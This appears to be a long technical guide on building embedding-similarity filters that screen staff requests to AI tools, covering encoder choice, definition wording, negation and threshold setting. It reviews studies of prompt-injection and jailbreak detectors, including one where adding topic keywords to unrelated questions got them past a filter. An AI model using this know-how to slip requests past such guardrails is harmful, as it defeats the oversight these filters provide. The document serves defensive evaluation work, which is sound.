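In every BTZSC dataset, each text belongs to one of the listed classes, so the model only has to pick the closest one. Most requests a filter receives match none of its definitions, and a high BTZSC score does not guarantee that an encoder can recognize this.

Marín explains why a model can have one of the two abilities without the other. The training of many decision models, like the contrastive loss, depends only on the differences between one text's scores. It doesn't fix their overall level, which can vary from one text to the next. Suppose a prohibited request has a cosine of 0.50 with the correct definition and 0.30 with the others, while a harmless request has a cosine of 0.55 with all of them. The encoder ranks the correct definition first for the prohibited request, but any threshold that catches that request also flags the harmless one.

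Marín's tests measure how much this matters on 900 everyday requests and support tickets, half of which have no correct option listed. Systems without a built-in way to abstain received "None of these" as an extra option.

| System | Correct decisions | Correct option ranked first, when there was one |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Router (embedding similarity) | 19.4% | 38.9% |
| Entailment model | 20.7% | 41.3% |
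| ZeroPoint | 53.6% | 43.8% |
| Three hosted Claude models | 57.0–60.3% | not measured |
| Three hosted GPT models | 58.0–59.9% | not measured |

A program that always answered "none of these" would have scored 50%, while Semantic Router scored 19.4%. That is almost exactly half of 38.9%, as if Semantic Router had got every case without a correct option wrong. It scored only 13.7% on a test in which those cases were film reviews and newsgroup posts unrelated to any of the listed support queues. The phrase "None of these" has an embedding like any other text, and there is no reason for a film review's embedding to be close to it. An administrator therefore can't create a default category by writing a definition for "anything else".

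Marín ran every system with its default settings, so a well-chosen threshold would probably have improved the result. On a larger set of eight tests, Semantic Router's scores had an AUC of 0.74, meaning that a random text with a correct option had a 74% chance of scoring above a random text without one. This is better than guessing (0.5) but far from good. With a threshold set to act on 95% of the texts with a correct option, the router would also have acted on 69% of those without one.

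ZeroPoint, Marín's own model, is a small joint scorer that ranks options only slightly better than Semantic Router but abstains far more reliably. Most of the improvement came from its training data, in which 30% of the lists had no correct option. When Marín retrained only the output layer without such lists, the share of correct decisions across the eight tests fell from 69.7% to 61.3%, even with a threshold fitted on separate data. A frozen encoder used with definitions has had no comparable training on the company's categories.

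Labelled examples can supply the missing information even for a weak encoder. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, kept all-MiniLM-L6-v2 but used training requests to learn the boundaries of the regions that known intents occupy. Their method rejects anything outside those regions, and it beat the other methods they tested on three datasets, including Banking77. But because it is no longer zero-shot, a company that has only definitions can't use it.

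One of Marín's tests closely resembles the problem of permitted requests that are similar to prohibited ones. It takes support tickets and removes the correct queue from the list, leaving similar queues that a system might wrongly choose. Every system, including the Claude and GPT models, scored between 12% and 22%, so all would have done better by always abstaining. This may be partly because ticket queues can be ambiguous even to a person. Still, the results suggest that replacing an embedding filter with a strong language model won't by itself solve the problem. *SO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of 21 decision models, also removes the correct option to test whether models notice that no valid answer is left.

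### Larger language models and overlap with training data

BTZSC's low intent scores for language models don't show the limit of what such models can do, because Aarab tested only models up to about 12 billion parameters. He wanted to focus on models fast and cheap enough for routine use. Today's strongest models are far more capable. On the everyday requests and simple tickets in Marín's test, the six hosted models were correct in 89% to 94% of their decisions, against 32% for Semantic Router.

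Aarab's prompt format may also have lowered the language models' scores, because they had to answer with a single letter or other character standing for one of up to 77 options. An older study, *Exploring Zero and Few-shot Techniques for Intent Classification* (Parikh, Tumbade and colleagues, 2023), gave models a description of each intent and asked them to write the intent's name. On MASSIVE, GPT-3 was right 73.9% of the time and Flan-T5-XXL 73.3%. Mistral-Nemo, which is slightly larger than Flan-T5-XXL, scored 39% in BTZSC on nearly the same set of intents. The models and descriptions also differed, so this doesn't prove that the answer format caused the gap, but a company comparing an encoder with a language model should let the language model answer in words.

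Language models are also no longer the only accurate alternative. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models on 92,000 questions. Some were models that, like Crivo, return a probability for each option in a single pass without writing any text. The largest of these matched or beat fast commercial language models on tasks that didn't involve acting as an agent, and took a quarter of the time.

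The models may also have already seen the test data. Aarab left out models whose developers list BTZSC's datasets as labelled training data, but many developers document their training only in part. Such overlap can raise scores a lot. Stekel ran a DeBERTa model that had been trained on labelled examples from all 22 datasets, using the same class descriptions, and it averaged 0.80. Aarab's DeBERTa model of the same design, trained only on general entailment data, averaged 0.59. An encoder whose score comes partly from familiar datasets will do worse on a company's newly written rules.

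The gap of 0.21 also roughly measures how much a filter loses without labelled examples. Few companies will have thousands of examples of each prohibited intent, but even a smaller number may be worth using.

BTZSC's intent texts are also short, averaging 13 tokens in Banking77 and 8 in MASSIVE, and all the datasets are in English. The results therefore don't show how an encoder would handle long requests or requests in other languages.

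### A procedure for shortlisting encoders

Published scores can rule out weak encoders, but the final choice needs a test on the company's own definitions and requests.

1. List the practical limits: the languages staff use, the longest text the filter must encode at once, the time allowed per request, and whether requests may leave the company's servers.
2. Choose three to five encoders that meet them. For English, gte-modernbert-base and gte-large-en-v1.5 are reasonable starting points, because they are fairly small and have different strengths. Include one larger encoder to check whether size helps, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as a baseline if a product already uses it.
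3. Follow each developer's instructions for preparing texts. Some encoders expect a prefix or an instruction before the text, and leaving it out can make a good encoder look bad.
4. Collect a few hundred permitted requests from real traffic, including as many related permitted requests as possible. Have several people write prohibited requests for each definition without seeing its wording, so that the test doesn't just reward repeated words.
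5. Score every request against every definition and compute the AUC for each definition separately, once with all permitted requests and once with only the related ones. The first figure will usually look good. The second is more useful for choosing between encoders.
6. Run one strong joint scorer or language model on the same requests. If it also fails on a definition, the definition or the labels may be at fault, and changing the encoder is unlikely to help.
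7. Measure the time per request on the hardware the filter will use, then keep the best two encoders. Better wording of the definitions can change which one wins, and an encoder with a good AUC may still have poor recall at the low false positive rate a company needs. Keep some of the requests aside for the final comparison, since the ones used for shortlisting will make the winner look slightly better than it is.

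## Writing the definitions

Once a company has settled on a frozen encoder, it can still change the definitions. The benchmark scores in the previous section provide little evidence of how much this helps, because Aarab did not tune the descriptions.

### Labels against sentences

In the main controlled study of wording, Hu and colleagues tested 12 encoders on four sets of requests: ATIS (up to 18 intents, all about air travel), SNIPS (7 intents), CLINC (150) and MASSIVE (60). For each request, the encoder picked the intent with the highest cosine similarity to it.

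They represented each intent both as the dataset's own label with spaces added, such as "Add To Playlist", and as a short sentence, such as "user wants to add a song to a playlist". Their guidelines called for each sentence to begin with "user wants", "user is asking" or "user is saying" and to keep the label's words or close synonyms, but some sentences did not follow these guidelines. The sentences averaged 8.5 tokens and the labels 1.9.

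Using sentences instead of labels raised the average score, which combines accuracy and macro F1, by 11.24 points, from 56.3 to 67.5 out of 100. The gain was 20 points on ATIS, where about 74% of the requests belong to a single intent, and averaged about 8 points on the other three datasets. Weak encoders gained most. The encoders' overall scores ranged from 46 to 65 with labels and from 65 to 72 with sentences. All 12 encoders were available by the end of 2023, so the absolute scores are dated, but the comparison is still useful.

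The sentences differ from the labels in content as well as form. CLINC's label "maybe" became "user is expressing uncertainty", which adds information missing from the label. Lamanov, Burnyshev and colleagues (2022), in *Template-based Approach to Zero-shot Intent Recognition*, isolated the effect of form better by using fixed templates, which turned "reset_settings" into "the user wants to reset settings". This raised F1 by 2 to 7 points on intents absent from the training data. But their model was a joint scorer trained on other intents, so the gain may not carry over to a frozen encoder. They also tried more templates and found no significant difference between them, which suggests the exact opening words matter little.

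Longer wording doesn't always help. When Yin and colleagues replaced the class names with dictionary definitions, accuracy on topics fell by almost half. Hu and colleagues probably got a different result because they kept most of the labels' words and described what a user wants, while a dictionary describes a word in language that few people would use in a request. The models also differed, so this is only a guess.

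### How much the exact wording matters

Hu and colleagues then tested whether their results depended on the sentences they had written. They used a small language model to paraphrase the sentences and scored 200 sets in which random paraphrases replaced half of the originals. The standard deviation of the scores was about 1 point on CLINC and MASSIVE, 2 on SNIPS and 4 on ATIS.

However, the reworded sets scored lower on average than the originals. With the best encoder, macro F1 fell from 78.5 to 73.8 on CLINC, from 89.0 to 87.0 on SNIPS and from 62.9 to 61.1 on MASSIVE. Half of the sentences were reworded, and the changes were mild because every paraphrase had to follow the same guidelines. The loss of almost 5 points on CLINC therefore suggests that careful wording is worth some effort.

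The averages also hide how individual definitions perform. With 150 intents, one definition can perform much worse while another improves, and the average barely changes. A company with five definitions, one of which covers its most serious risk, can't rely on errors cancelling out.

### Topic against action

This study's error analysis is more useful to a filter's designer than its scores. For example, requests to play a song were confused with requests to add one to a playlist, because embeddings reflect a request's topic and objects more than its action.

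Encoders can also confuse intents that share an action. SNIPS has one intent for finding a creative work and another for finding a film screening, and the encoders confused the two. Similarly, a definition about sending customer records outside the company may match requests to send other things outside it, such as a press release to a journalist.

One sentence is also a poor definition of a broad category. CLINC has an intent for small talk and MASSIVE has one for general questions, and both cover far more subjects than neighbouring intents. A single embedding can't be close to all those subjects. In a company's rules, "misuse of company data" would be similarly broad, since it could include anything from selling a client list to reading a colleague's salary.

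ATIS was also difficult because all its requests concern air travel, and the encoders rated requests with different intents almost as similar as requests with the same intent. Traffic at many companies probably has the same problem, because most of the staff write about the same products and customers. A definition that mainly names the company's line of business will match a lot of ordinary work.

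Hu and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the request. A language model with 1.6 billion parameters first rephrased it in the same form as the descriptions. A second program found the objects in the original sentence and blanked them out, so that "i want to watch animated movies at Showcase Cinemas" kept only "i want to watch" and "at". The classifier then added the embeddings of the original and the rephrased version, and included the blanked version only when at least two of the three closest intents shared an object.

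This added another 3.16 points on average, though one of the 12 encoders gained nothing. Confusions between intents that share objects fell by about 19%. The blanked version was useful only alongside the original request. With the best encoder, it scored 44.8 on its own, against 71.6 for the original.

Blanking out objects would suit few filters, because the object is often much of what makes a request prohibited. If the filter removes "the full client list" and "our reseller" from the employee's request, little remains except "draft an email", which is harmless. Rephrasing is more promising, but it needs a language model call for every request, which gives up much of the method's speed and low cost.

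To allow for this weakness, a definition should name the action and whatever makes it prohibited, such as the recipient or the purpose, and mention the topic only once. A string of near-synonyms like "customer records, client lists, contact details and account data" probably makes the embedding more about customer data and less about sending it anywhere.

In about two thirds of the remaining errors, the correct intent ranked second or third, so a second model given a short list could correct many of them.

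### Rewriting definitions from observed mistakes

Hu and colleagues wrote their sentences once, without looking at the errors first. In *Iterative Definition Refinement for Zero-Shot Classification via LLM-Based Semantic Prototype Optimization*, Rehmat, Saeed and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise the definitions repeatedly. They tested this with 13 frozen encoders on a collection of web pages in 10 categories, such as gambling and online shops, and a collection of news articles in 17 categories.

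A language model wrote the first definitions from the category names. In each round, a program classified labelled texts with the current definitions, then gave a language model the score and examples from the categories that the encoder most often confused. The language model proposed new definitions of at most two sentences each, which the program scored. The most elaborate version also showed the language model its earlier attempts and sometimes accepted a lower-scoring set in the early rounds to avoid getting stuck.

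That version raised macro F1 for every encoder, by about 10 points on average on both collections, compared with definitions that were already full sentences. These gains are somewhat inflated because Rehmat and colleagues report the best combination of language model and settings for each encoder. A simpler version, which gave the language model one random labelled text per round, gained 9.8 points on web pages and 7.5 on news. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving the language model real texts and keeping the definitions that scored best.

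The revisions helped by replacing general descriptions with specific features of the pages. At first, the definition of online shops described sites that "sell physical or digital products directly to consumers or businesses online". After 65 rounds, it listed features such as "clear listings, pricing, shopping cart functionality". The definition of business sites also moved from general phrases like "industry resources" to "technical specifications". A filter's definition should likewise use words that would appear in a request. For example, someone leaking a client list might write "email", "client list" and "reseller", but probably not "unauthorised disclosure".

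This procedure needs labelled texts. Rehmat and colleagues used 200 per category for the revisions and at least another 200 to track progress. A company with that many examples of a prohibited intent could train a classifier instead. A smaller version is still practical. An administrator looks at the highest-scoring permitted requests and the lowest-scoring prohibited ones, rewrites the definition, and checks the new version on requests not used in the rewriting.

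This task also differs from filtering because its categories were mostly topics and every text belonged to one of them. A revision that separates gambling from video games may not separate either from everything else. For a filter, the mistakes that guide the rewriting should include related permitted requests that it wrongly matched.

### Negation and exceptions

Written policies contain many exceptions, and administrators tend to copy them into definitions. A sample rule from WitnessAI, for example, bans sharing code but allows sharing regex. Matching by cosine similarity is likely to misapply such a rule, because encoders give very little weight to words like "not" and "except".

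Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. With gte-large-en-v1.5, which the previous section suggested as a possible starting point, the cosine similarity was 0.86 for the paraphrase and 0.95 for the negation. Eight of the nine encoders in this example scored the negation as more similar than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. Across a larger set of sentence pairs, encoders gave a sentence and its negation about the same similarity as two sentences that people had rated "roughly equivalent".

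Embeddings also handle negation poorly in requests. In *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested whether a request like "I want to order a pizza" was closer to another request with the same intent than to a negated one, such as "I don't want to order pizza". The request with the same intent was closer in only 19% to 24% of cases, depending on the encoder. A filter may therefore flag an employee who writes "draft an email to our reseller, but don't include any customer records".

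The best evidence on exceptions comes from a study of search engines. Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, used 3,452 queries that ask for one thing and exclude another, such as the location of one airport "without bringing up" a second. With four recent encoders from OpenAI and Qwen, a document about the excluded thing still reached the top five results for 73% to 89% of the queries. In a filter, the definition corresponds to the query and the request to the document, so a definition that ends "except anonymised records" will tend to attract requests about anonymised records.

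Kim and colleagues improved the results by scoring the exclusion as a separate text and subtracting part of its score. Adapted to a filter, with r as the request, d as the definition and x as the exception, the rule would be

score = cos(e(r), e(d)) − β cos(e(r), e(x))

where β sets how strongly the exception counts. In their search tests, a β of 0.2 cut the share of queries that returned the excluded document by 19 to 22 percentage points, averaged over several lengths of result list, while recall of the right document fell by less than half a point. A β of 1 nearly eliminated the excluded documents but reduced recall from about 94% to between 78% and 84%.

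This could help in the invented example from the section on scoring, where no threshold could get all three requests right. Suppose the administrator adds the exception "the user wants to count or summarise customer records", with the embedding (0, 0.8, 0.6), and sets β to 0.3.

| Request | Cosine with definition | Cosine with exception | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prohibited request | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.816 |
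| Related permitted request | 0.872 | 0.80 | 0.632 |
| Reworded prohibited request | 0.80 | 0.224 | 0.733 |

A threshold of 0.70 now separates them. An ordinary definition of the harmless request could not separate them, because adding a definition never lowers a score.

Kim and colleagues found that the subtraction also lowered the scores of relevant documents that mentioned the excluded thing in passing. A filter would likewise score a prohibited request too low if it mentioned the exception, so an administrator should measure recall again after adding an exception. Kim and colleagues also rescaled the scores across a whole collection of documents before subtracting, which a filter can't do with a single request. Their values of β therefore don't apply to a filter, and a company would have to choose its own using test requests.

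A definition should leave out exceptions that depend on who is asking, because the encoder computes the embedding only from the text of the request. Suppose a hospital prohibits looking up a patient's medical history "except for medical staff". If a nurse and a receptionist both type "what did Mr Lee's last blood test show?", the encoder produces the same embedding for both. The definition should describe only the lookup, and a separate setting should use the hospital's login system to apply the rule only to people who aren't medical staff.

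Another option is to change the encoder. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, trained an encoder on 248,000 sets of three sentences, in which a negated sentence served as the wrong match. Before training, "Global warming is real" had a cosine of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". Afterwards the figures were 0.39 and 0.85. On a test of paired queries that differ in negation, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 8% to 41%, where guessing would give 25%. But the average score on ordinary search tasks fell from 43 to 36. Cao proposes a smaller change, which leaves the encoder frozen and gives more weight to the entries of the embedding that respond to negation.

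### Definitions or example lists

A company that has real examples of prohibited requests can use them alongside a definition or in place of it. Zhang and colleagues measured how much examples improve accuracy on three sets of intents. With only the name of each intent, four encoders chose correctly 61% to 68% of the time. Averaging the name's embedding with those of ten labelled requests raised this to between 83% and 86%.

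Better definitions would close part of that gap, since Hu and colleagues gained about 8 points on most datasets by replacing names with sentences. The examples also came from the same datasets as the test requests, so the two were similar in style. A company's own examples will help less if future requests differ from them. Even so, ten real requests will probably improve matching more than any amount of rewording the definitions.

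Invented examples seem to help less than real ones. Hu and colleagues also generated synthetic requests for each intent and found no significant improvement over their descriptions. An administrator who has never seen a real case therefore has little reason to prefer a list of made-up requests to a good one-sentence description.

When there are several examples, the filter can compare each request with the closest one, as API7's gateway does, or with the average of their embeddings, called a centroid. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, tested a centroid on a chatbot that answers questions about Japan's export controls. They averaged the embeddings of 86 expert-written questions and refused any request too far from that average. For comparison, they trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier that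 draws a boundary between two groups, on the same 86 questions and 86 unrelated ones.

They then put one to five random export-control terms in front of unrelated questions to see whether the added words would get the questions past the filter. The table gives the share of 336 such questions that each method refused.

| Encoder | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | Classifier, 1 term | Classifier, 5 terms |
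|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-bert-base-ja-en | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |
| bert-base-japanese | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |
| bge-m3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |

Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid resists added keywords better than the classifier, but their results support this only for the largest encoder. With the other four, the classifier refused more questions at every number of added terms. Rzepka and colleagues don't report how many genuine export-control questions each method refused. A centroid with a very strict threshold would refuse nearly everything, so even the 100% refusal rate is hard to interpret.

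This chatbot needs a topic filter, which only has to recognise whether a question concerns export controls. Most of the centroids collapsed after five added words even on this easier task, which is a bad sign for intent filters, because permitted requests usually contain the topic words too. The study doesn't establish whether a centroid works better than the closest example, but a centroid can represent a broad category poorly. If half of the examples concern emailing client lists and half concern uploading records to a website, the average falls between the two groups and may be close to neither.

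A reasonable compromise is to start with a definition, add real requests as they turn up, and keep each as a separate entry.

### A bad definition and a better one

A company's first attempt at its rule on customer records might be copied from a policy document:

> Customer data. Staff must not misuse or share confidential client information, except the billing team, and except when the names are removed.

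The opening names a topic, so the definition will match the colleague's request to count records by region. "Misuse or share" covers too many actions for one embedding. "Must not" states the rule, and no request will resemble it. The two exceptions will probably make the definition match requests about billing and anonymised data, which the company wanted to allow.

A better version is:

> The user wants to send customer records to someone outside the company.

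This definition names one action, one object and the detail that makes the action prohibited. It has no exceptions. The company can exempt the billing team through its user groups. It can also score each request against a separate text, "the user wants to share customer figures with the names removed", and subtract that score if tests show that this helps.

The sentence is still fairly abstract, and the requests it should catch may look quite different from one another. The company could split it into three:

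> The user wants to email a list of customers to a reseller, supplier or other outside firm.
>
> The user wants to upload customer records to an outside website or app.
>
> The user wants to take customers' contact details to a new job.

Each of these describes a situation staff might write about, in words they might use. Requests that fit the third would be hard to match to the general version, since someone who is changing jobs may never mention sending anything to anyone. When the filter flags a request, the security team can also see which situation it matched.

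Each definition produces its own false alarms, so a company should keep a split only if, at the same false positive rate, it catches prohibited requests that the single sentence missed.

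## Setting the threshold

Once the encoder and definitions are in place, the administrator chooses the score at which the filter flags a request. At most companies, permitted requests far outnumber prohibited ones, so false alarms usually limit how low the administrator can set the threshold.

### How many flags will be wrong

Suppose staff send a million requests, of which 1,000 are prohibited. With a false positive rate of 1%, the filter wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 permitted requests. The number of correct flags depends on recall, which can vary widely. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) reports recall of 91.9%, 23.0% and 3.3% on three sets of unsafe prompts, using the same encoder and a false positive rate of about 1%.

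| Recall | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91.9% | 919 | 9,990 | 8.4% |
| 23.0% | 230 | 9,990 | 2.3% |
| 3.3% | 33 | 9,990 | 0.3% |

Even with the best recall, a reviewer would read about 12 flagged requests for each one that was prohibited, and about 44 with recall of 23%.

The last column is precision. If r is recall, f is the false positive rate and p is the share of requests that are prohibited, then

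precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

When p is small, precision depends mostly on the ratio of f to p. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example with recall fixed at 90%. If 1% of cases are attacks and the false positive rate is 1%, precision is 47.6%. If only 0.1% of cases are attacks, the false positive rate has to fall to 0.1% to keep precision about the same. The company in the table would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, with recall still at 91.9%, for half of its flags to be correct.

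How much precision a company needs depends on what happens after the filter flags a request. A warning takes the employee a few seconds to dismiss, while a block may stop someone from doing their job. 0DIN's *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic*, a guide to a trained classifier that screens prompts for attacks, suggests weighting each kind of mistake by how bad it is and choosing the threshold with the lowest weighted total. Suppose the company thinks one missed request is as bad as 20 wrong flags. Raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% adds 8,991 wrong flags, so it is worthwhile only if the filter catches at least 450 more of the 1,000 prohibited requests.

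### Why a high AUC can hide low recall

AUC is the chance that a random prohibited request scores above a random permitted one. It also equals the filter's average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% are a hundredth of that range, so recall at those rates can change the AUC by at most 0.01. A filter that catches no prohibited requests at false positive rates below 1%, and all of them at higher rates, would have an AUC of 0.99.

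Related permitted requests can easily cause this problem. Suppose they make up 5% of permitted traffic and score above 90% of the prohibited requests, while the other 95% of permitted traffic scores below every prohibited request. The AUC is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.955, which looks excellent. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the filter can flag only a fifth of the related permitted requests, so the threshold must be above the scores of 90% of the prohibited requests, and recall is only 10%. If the company accepted a false positive rate of just over 5%, recall would rise to 100%.

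Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a jump of this kind in a detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The detector uses a language model's internal activity instead of text embeddings. For one type of jailbreak, its AUC was 0.942, but its recall rose from 11.4% at a false positive rate of 5.4% to 100% at 7.6%. Across 16 combinations of detector and language model, the highest average AUC was 0.962, but average recall at a 1% false positive rate never exceeded 41.6%.

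Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, tested something closer to an embedding filter, a simple classifier trained on a frozen BGE encoder's embeddings of 694 labelled prompts. On new prompts from the same sources, its AUC was 0.93 and its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 51%. On prompts from other sources, these fell to 0.83 and 19%. A fully trained RoBERTa model had only a slightly higher AUC on those prompts, 0.87, but its recall was 44%.

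AUC also doesn't reflect how rare prohibited requests are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.879. At a threshold that catches 80% of attacks, only 0.4% of its flags would be correct if attacks made up 0.1% of cases. AUC is still useful for discarding weak encoders and definitions early on, but a company should make the final choice by recall at the false positive rate it can accept.

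### A test with 13,811 unsafe prompts

Alanova and colleagues tested similarity matching with a frozen encoder. They began with 15,237 unsafe English prompts from a public collection of prompt-injection attacks, which are texts meant to make a model ignore its instructions. After removing duplicates, very short texts and malformed ones, they kept a prompt only if at least one of two guard models also classified it as unsafe. The remaining 13,811 prompts became the reference list. The filter scored each new prompt by its highest cosine similarity to any prompt on the list.

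The list therefore contains examples rather than definitions. Because it has thousands of entries, a new attack that reuses familiar wording probably closely matches one of them, but a harmless prompt is also more likely to resemble one by chance. Both kinds of match are less likely with a filter that has only ten definitions, so the exact figures don't apply to it.

The table gives the English results for BGE-M3, the main encoder in the study.

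| Benchmark | Contents | AUC | Recall at about 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Other prompts from the collection used for the list | 0.829 | 25.6% |
| 2 | Templated prompt-injection attacks | 0.993 | 91.9% |
| 3 | JailbreakBench, with varied harmful requests | 0.618 or 0.719 | 23.0% |
| 4 | Nvidia's Aegis 2.0, with many kinds of unsafe content | 0.615 | 3.3% |

The paper gives both values for benchmark 3. The higher one is more plausible, because translations of the same prompts had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.70, and the English originals should match an English list at least as well.

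The filter worked well only on benchmark 2, where attacks follow a few familiar patterns. It probably failed on benchmark 4 partly because its list is a collection of prompt-injection attacks, which may contain nothing like many of the unsafe requests in Aegis. Definitions written for the Aegis categories might do better, but Alanova and colleagues didn't test any. Changing the encoder made little difference on benchmark 4, where recall was 3.9% with multilingual-e5-large and 3.8% with jina-embeddings-v3.

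Alanova and colleagues also translated the prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, using Google Translate and an open model called M2M100. With BGE-M3, recall fell to 78.5–87.7% on benchmark 2 and 14–21% on benchmark 3, but was slightly higher than in English on benchmark 4, at 4.5–6.4%. Recall therefore varied much more with the kind of request than with the language. These results use a separate threshold for each language. On benchmark 1, the threshold for about 1% false positives was 0.79 in English and 0.73 to 0.75 in the other languages, so a company that set its threshold using only English requests would catch fewer of the translated ones.

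Even the English recall figures are best cases, because the threshold also varied by benchmark. It was 0.68 for benchmark 2 and about 0.805 for benchmarks 3 and 4. A company has to choose its threshold before it knows which kind of request will arrive. Alanova and colleagues proposed a single threshold of 0.66, which they describe as approximating the 1% limit, but judging by their appendix, it doesn't come close to that limit on three of the four benchmarks.

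The evidence comes from tables of results for reference lists of different lengths. With the full list, the English false positive rates on benchmarks 1 to 4 were 80%, 2%, 55% and 12%. The tables don't state a threshold, but the figures are consistent with 0.66. On benchmark 2, for example, the recall of 94.0% and false positive rate of 1.8% fall between the results given elsewhere for thresholds of 0.649 and 0.666.

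A false positive rate of 80% on benchmark 1 is hard to reconcile with the study's most impressive result, which comes from the same benchmark. Alanova and colleagues report that placing the filter in front of three language models cut successful attacks by an average of 96.2%. In their abstract, they describe such reductions as occurring "under strict low–false-positive constraints".

The appendix shows that the 96.2% can't come from the 1% threshold. It gives the number of attacks that succeeded despite the filter and their share of the unsafe prompts that got past it. Dividing the number by the share gives the total that got past. With the model Qwen3-4B and M2M100's Russian translations, five attacks succeeded, which was 62.5% of the total, so eight prompts got past. Wherever the total can be calculated, it is between 4 and 14 out of 500. The filter must therefore have blocked at least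 97% of the unsafe prompts, but the 1% threshold would have blocked only 20% to 26%.

The 96.2% and the 80% probably don't share a threshold either. The table with the 80% figure has recall of 70% to 91% for translated prompts, which is also well below 97%, so the attack test seems to have used an even lower threshold for those prompts. At the table's threshold, the filter already flagged 29% to 55% of harmless translated prompts, so the 96.2% reduction almost certainly came with more false alarms than that. The calculation is impossible for the English originals because no attack succeeded after filtering. In either case, blocking a large share of all traffic will stop most attacks, so the 96.2% reduction is weak evidence of how the filter would perform at a tolerable false positive rate.

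The filter reduced successful attacks by an average of 50.0% on benchmark 2, 43.7% on benchmark 3 and 18.6% on benchmark 4. The reduction on benchmark 2 is smaller than the filter's recall suggests because the prompts it missed were often the more effective ones. In 19 of 21 combinations of language model and translation, counting the English originals, attacks succeeded more often among the prompts that passed the filter than among all the unsafe prompts. With Qwen3-4B and Russian prompts translated by M2M100, the filter blocked about 72% of the unsafe prompts but only 53% of the successful attacks. Recall weights all prohibited requests equally, so it can overstate how much harm a filter prevents.

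### Default thresholds

Vendors differ on whether to suggest a threshold. WSO2 sets a default of 0.65 for its Semantic Prompt Guard, whichever supported encoder the customer connects, and advises adjusting it after observing the results. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guardrail*, the guide to a similar feature in another of its products, uses 80% in every example. API7 requires administrators to enter a threshold. It uses 0.47 in one example but warns that this is not a recommendation for production. Before version 1.0.0, API7's product applied 0.75 if administrators left the setting blank, and upgraded policies keep that value.

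Different encoders produce cosine similarities on different scales, so no default threshold can suit them all. WSO2's sample configuration for Semantic Prompt Guard uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. When API7 tested this encoder with its own example lists, half of the prohibited English requests scored below 0.448, and the highest-scoring permitted request reached 0.498. The default threshold of 0.65 would have caused no false alarms in that test but missed more than half of the prohibited requests. An administrator who kept it might think the filter was working well, because nobody would complain about blocked work.

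### A procedure for choosing the threshold

1. **Collect the requests.** The team can build on the prohibited, related permitted and unrelated requests it used to choose an encoder, adding more permitted ones from the company's own traffic, in every language staff use. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from a curated collection, and it then flagged 12% to 27% of real users' prompts, depending on the language model. Setting the threshold on real prompts corrected this, but on one model average recall fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

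2. **Set a limit on false alarms.** If staff send 10,000 requests a day and the security team can deal with 20 wrong flags, the false positive rate can be at most 0.2%. This rate should reflect the normal mix of traffic. The detector of hijacked agents with an AUC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases and 38.7% of harmless cases chosen to be difficult. If related permitted requests make up half of the test set but only 5% of real traffic, the team should measure the two groups separately and weight the results. A threshold that flags 3% of related requests and 0.05% of unrelated ones has an overall rate of 0.05 × 3% + 0.95 × 0.05%, or about 0.2%.

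3. **Divide the requests into two sets.** The team uses one set to choose the threshold and the other to measure the results. The second set should contain only requests that played no part in choosing the encoder or wording the definitions. Requests by the same author or with nearly the same wording should stay in the same set, or the test will be too easy. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, studied a filter that measures word overlap between an AI agent's reply and the documents it has retrieved. He set the threshold so that at most 3 of 192 legitimate replies would trigger it. On 192 replies to differently worded requests, it wrongly flagged 15 from one language model and 69 from another.

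4. **Score the permitted requests and check the highest scores by hand.** A few mislabelled requests can ruin the threshold. With 1,000 supposedly permitted requests and a limit of 1%, the ten highest scores may lie above the threshold. If those ten requests are really prohibited, the filter will end up with a threshold that catches only requests scoring as high as they do. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, deliberately put high-scoring harmful prompts into 1% of such a set. When they reset the threshold on it, their detector caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The team doesn't need to read the low-scoring requests, because they have no effect on the threshold.

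5. **Choose the threshold.** With 5,000 permitted requests and a limit of 0.2%, the filter may flag ten of them, so the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest score.

6. **Measure the results on the second set.** The team should report the false positive rate and the recall for each definition, with a range of uncertainty for both. Ten wrong flags among 5,000 permitted requests are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.37%. 0DIN recommends at least 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, and 1,000 or more of each to distinguish a false positive rate of 2% from one of 5%. A limit as low as 0.2% needs several thousand permitted requests.

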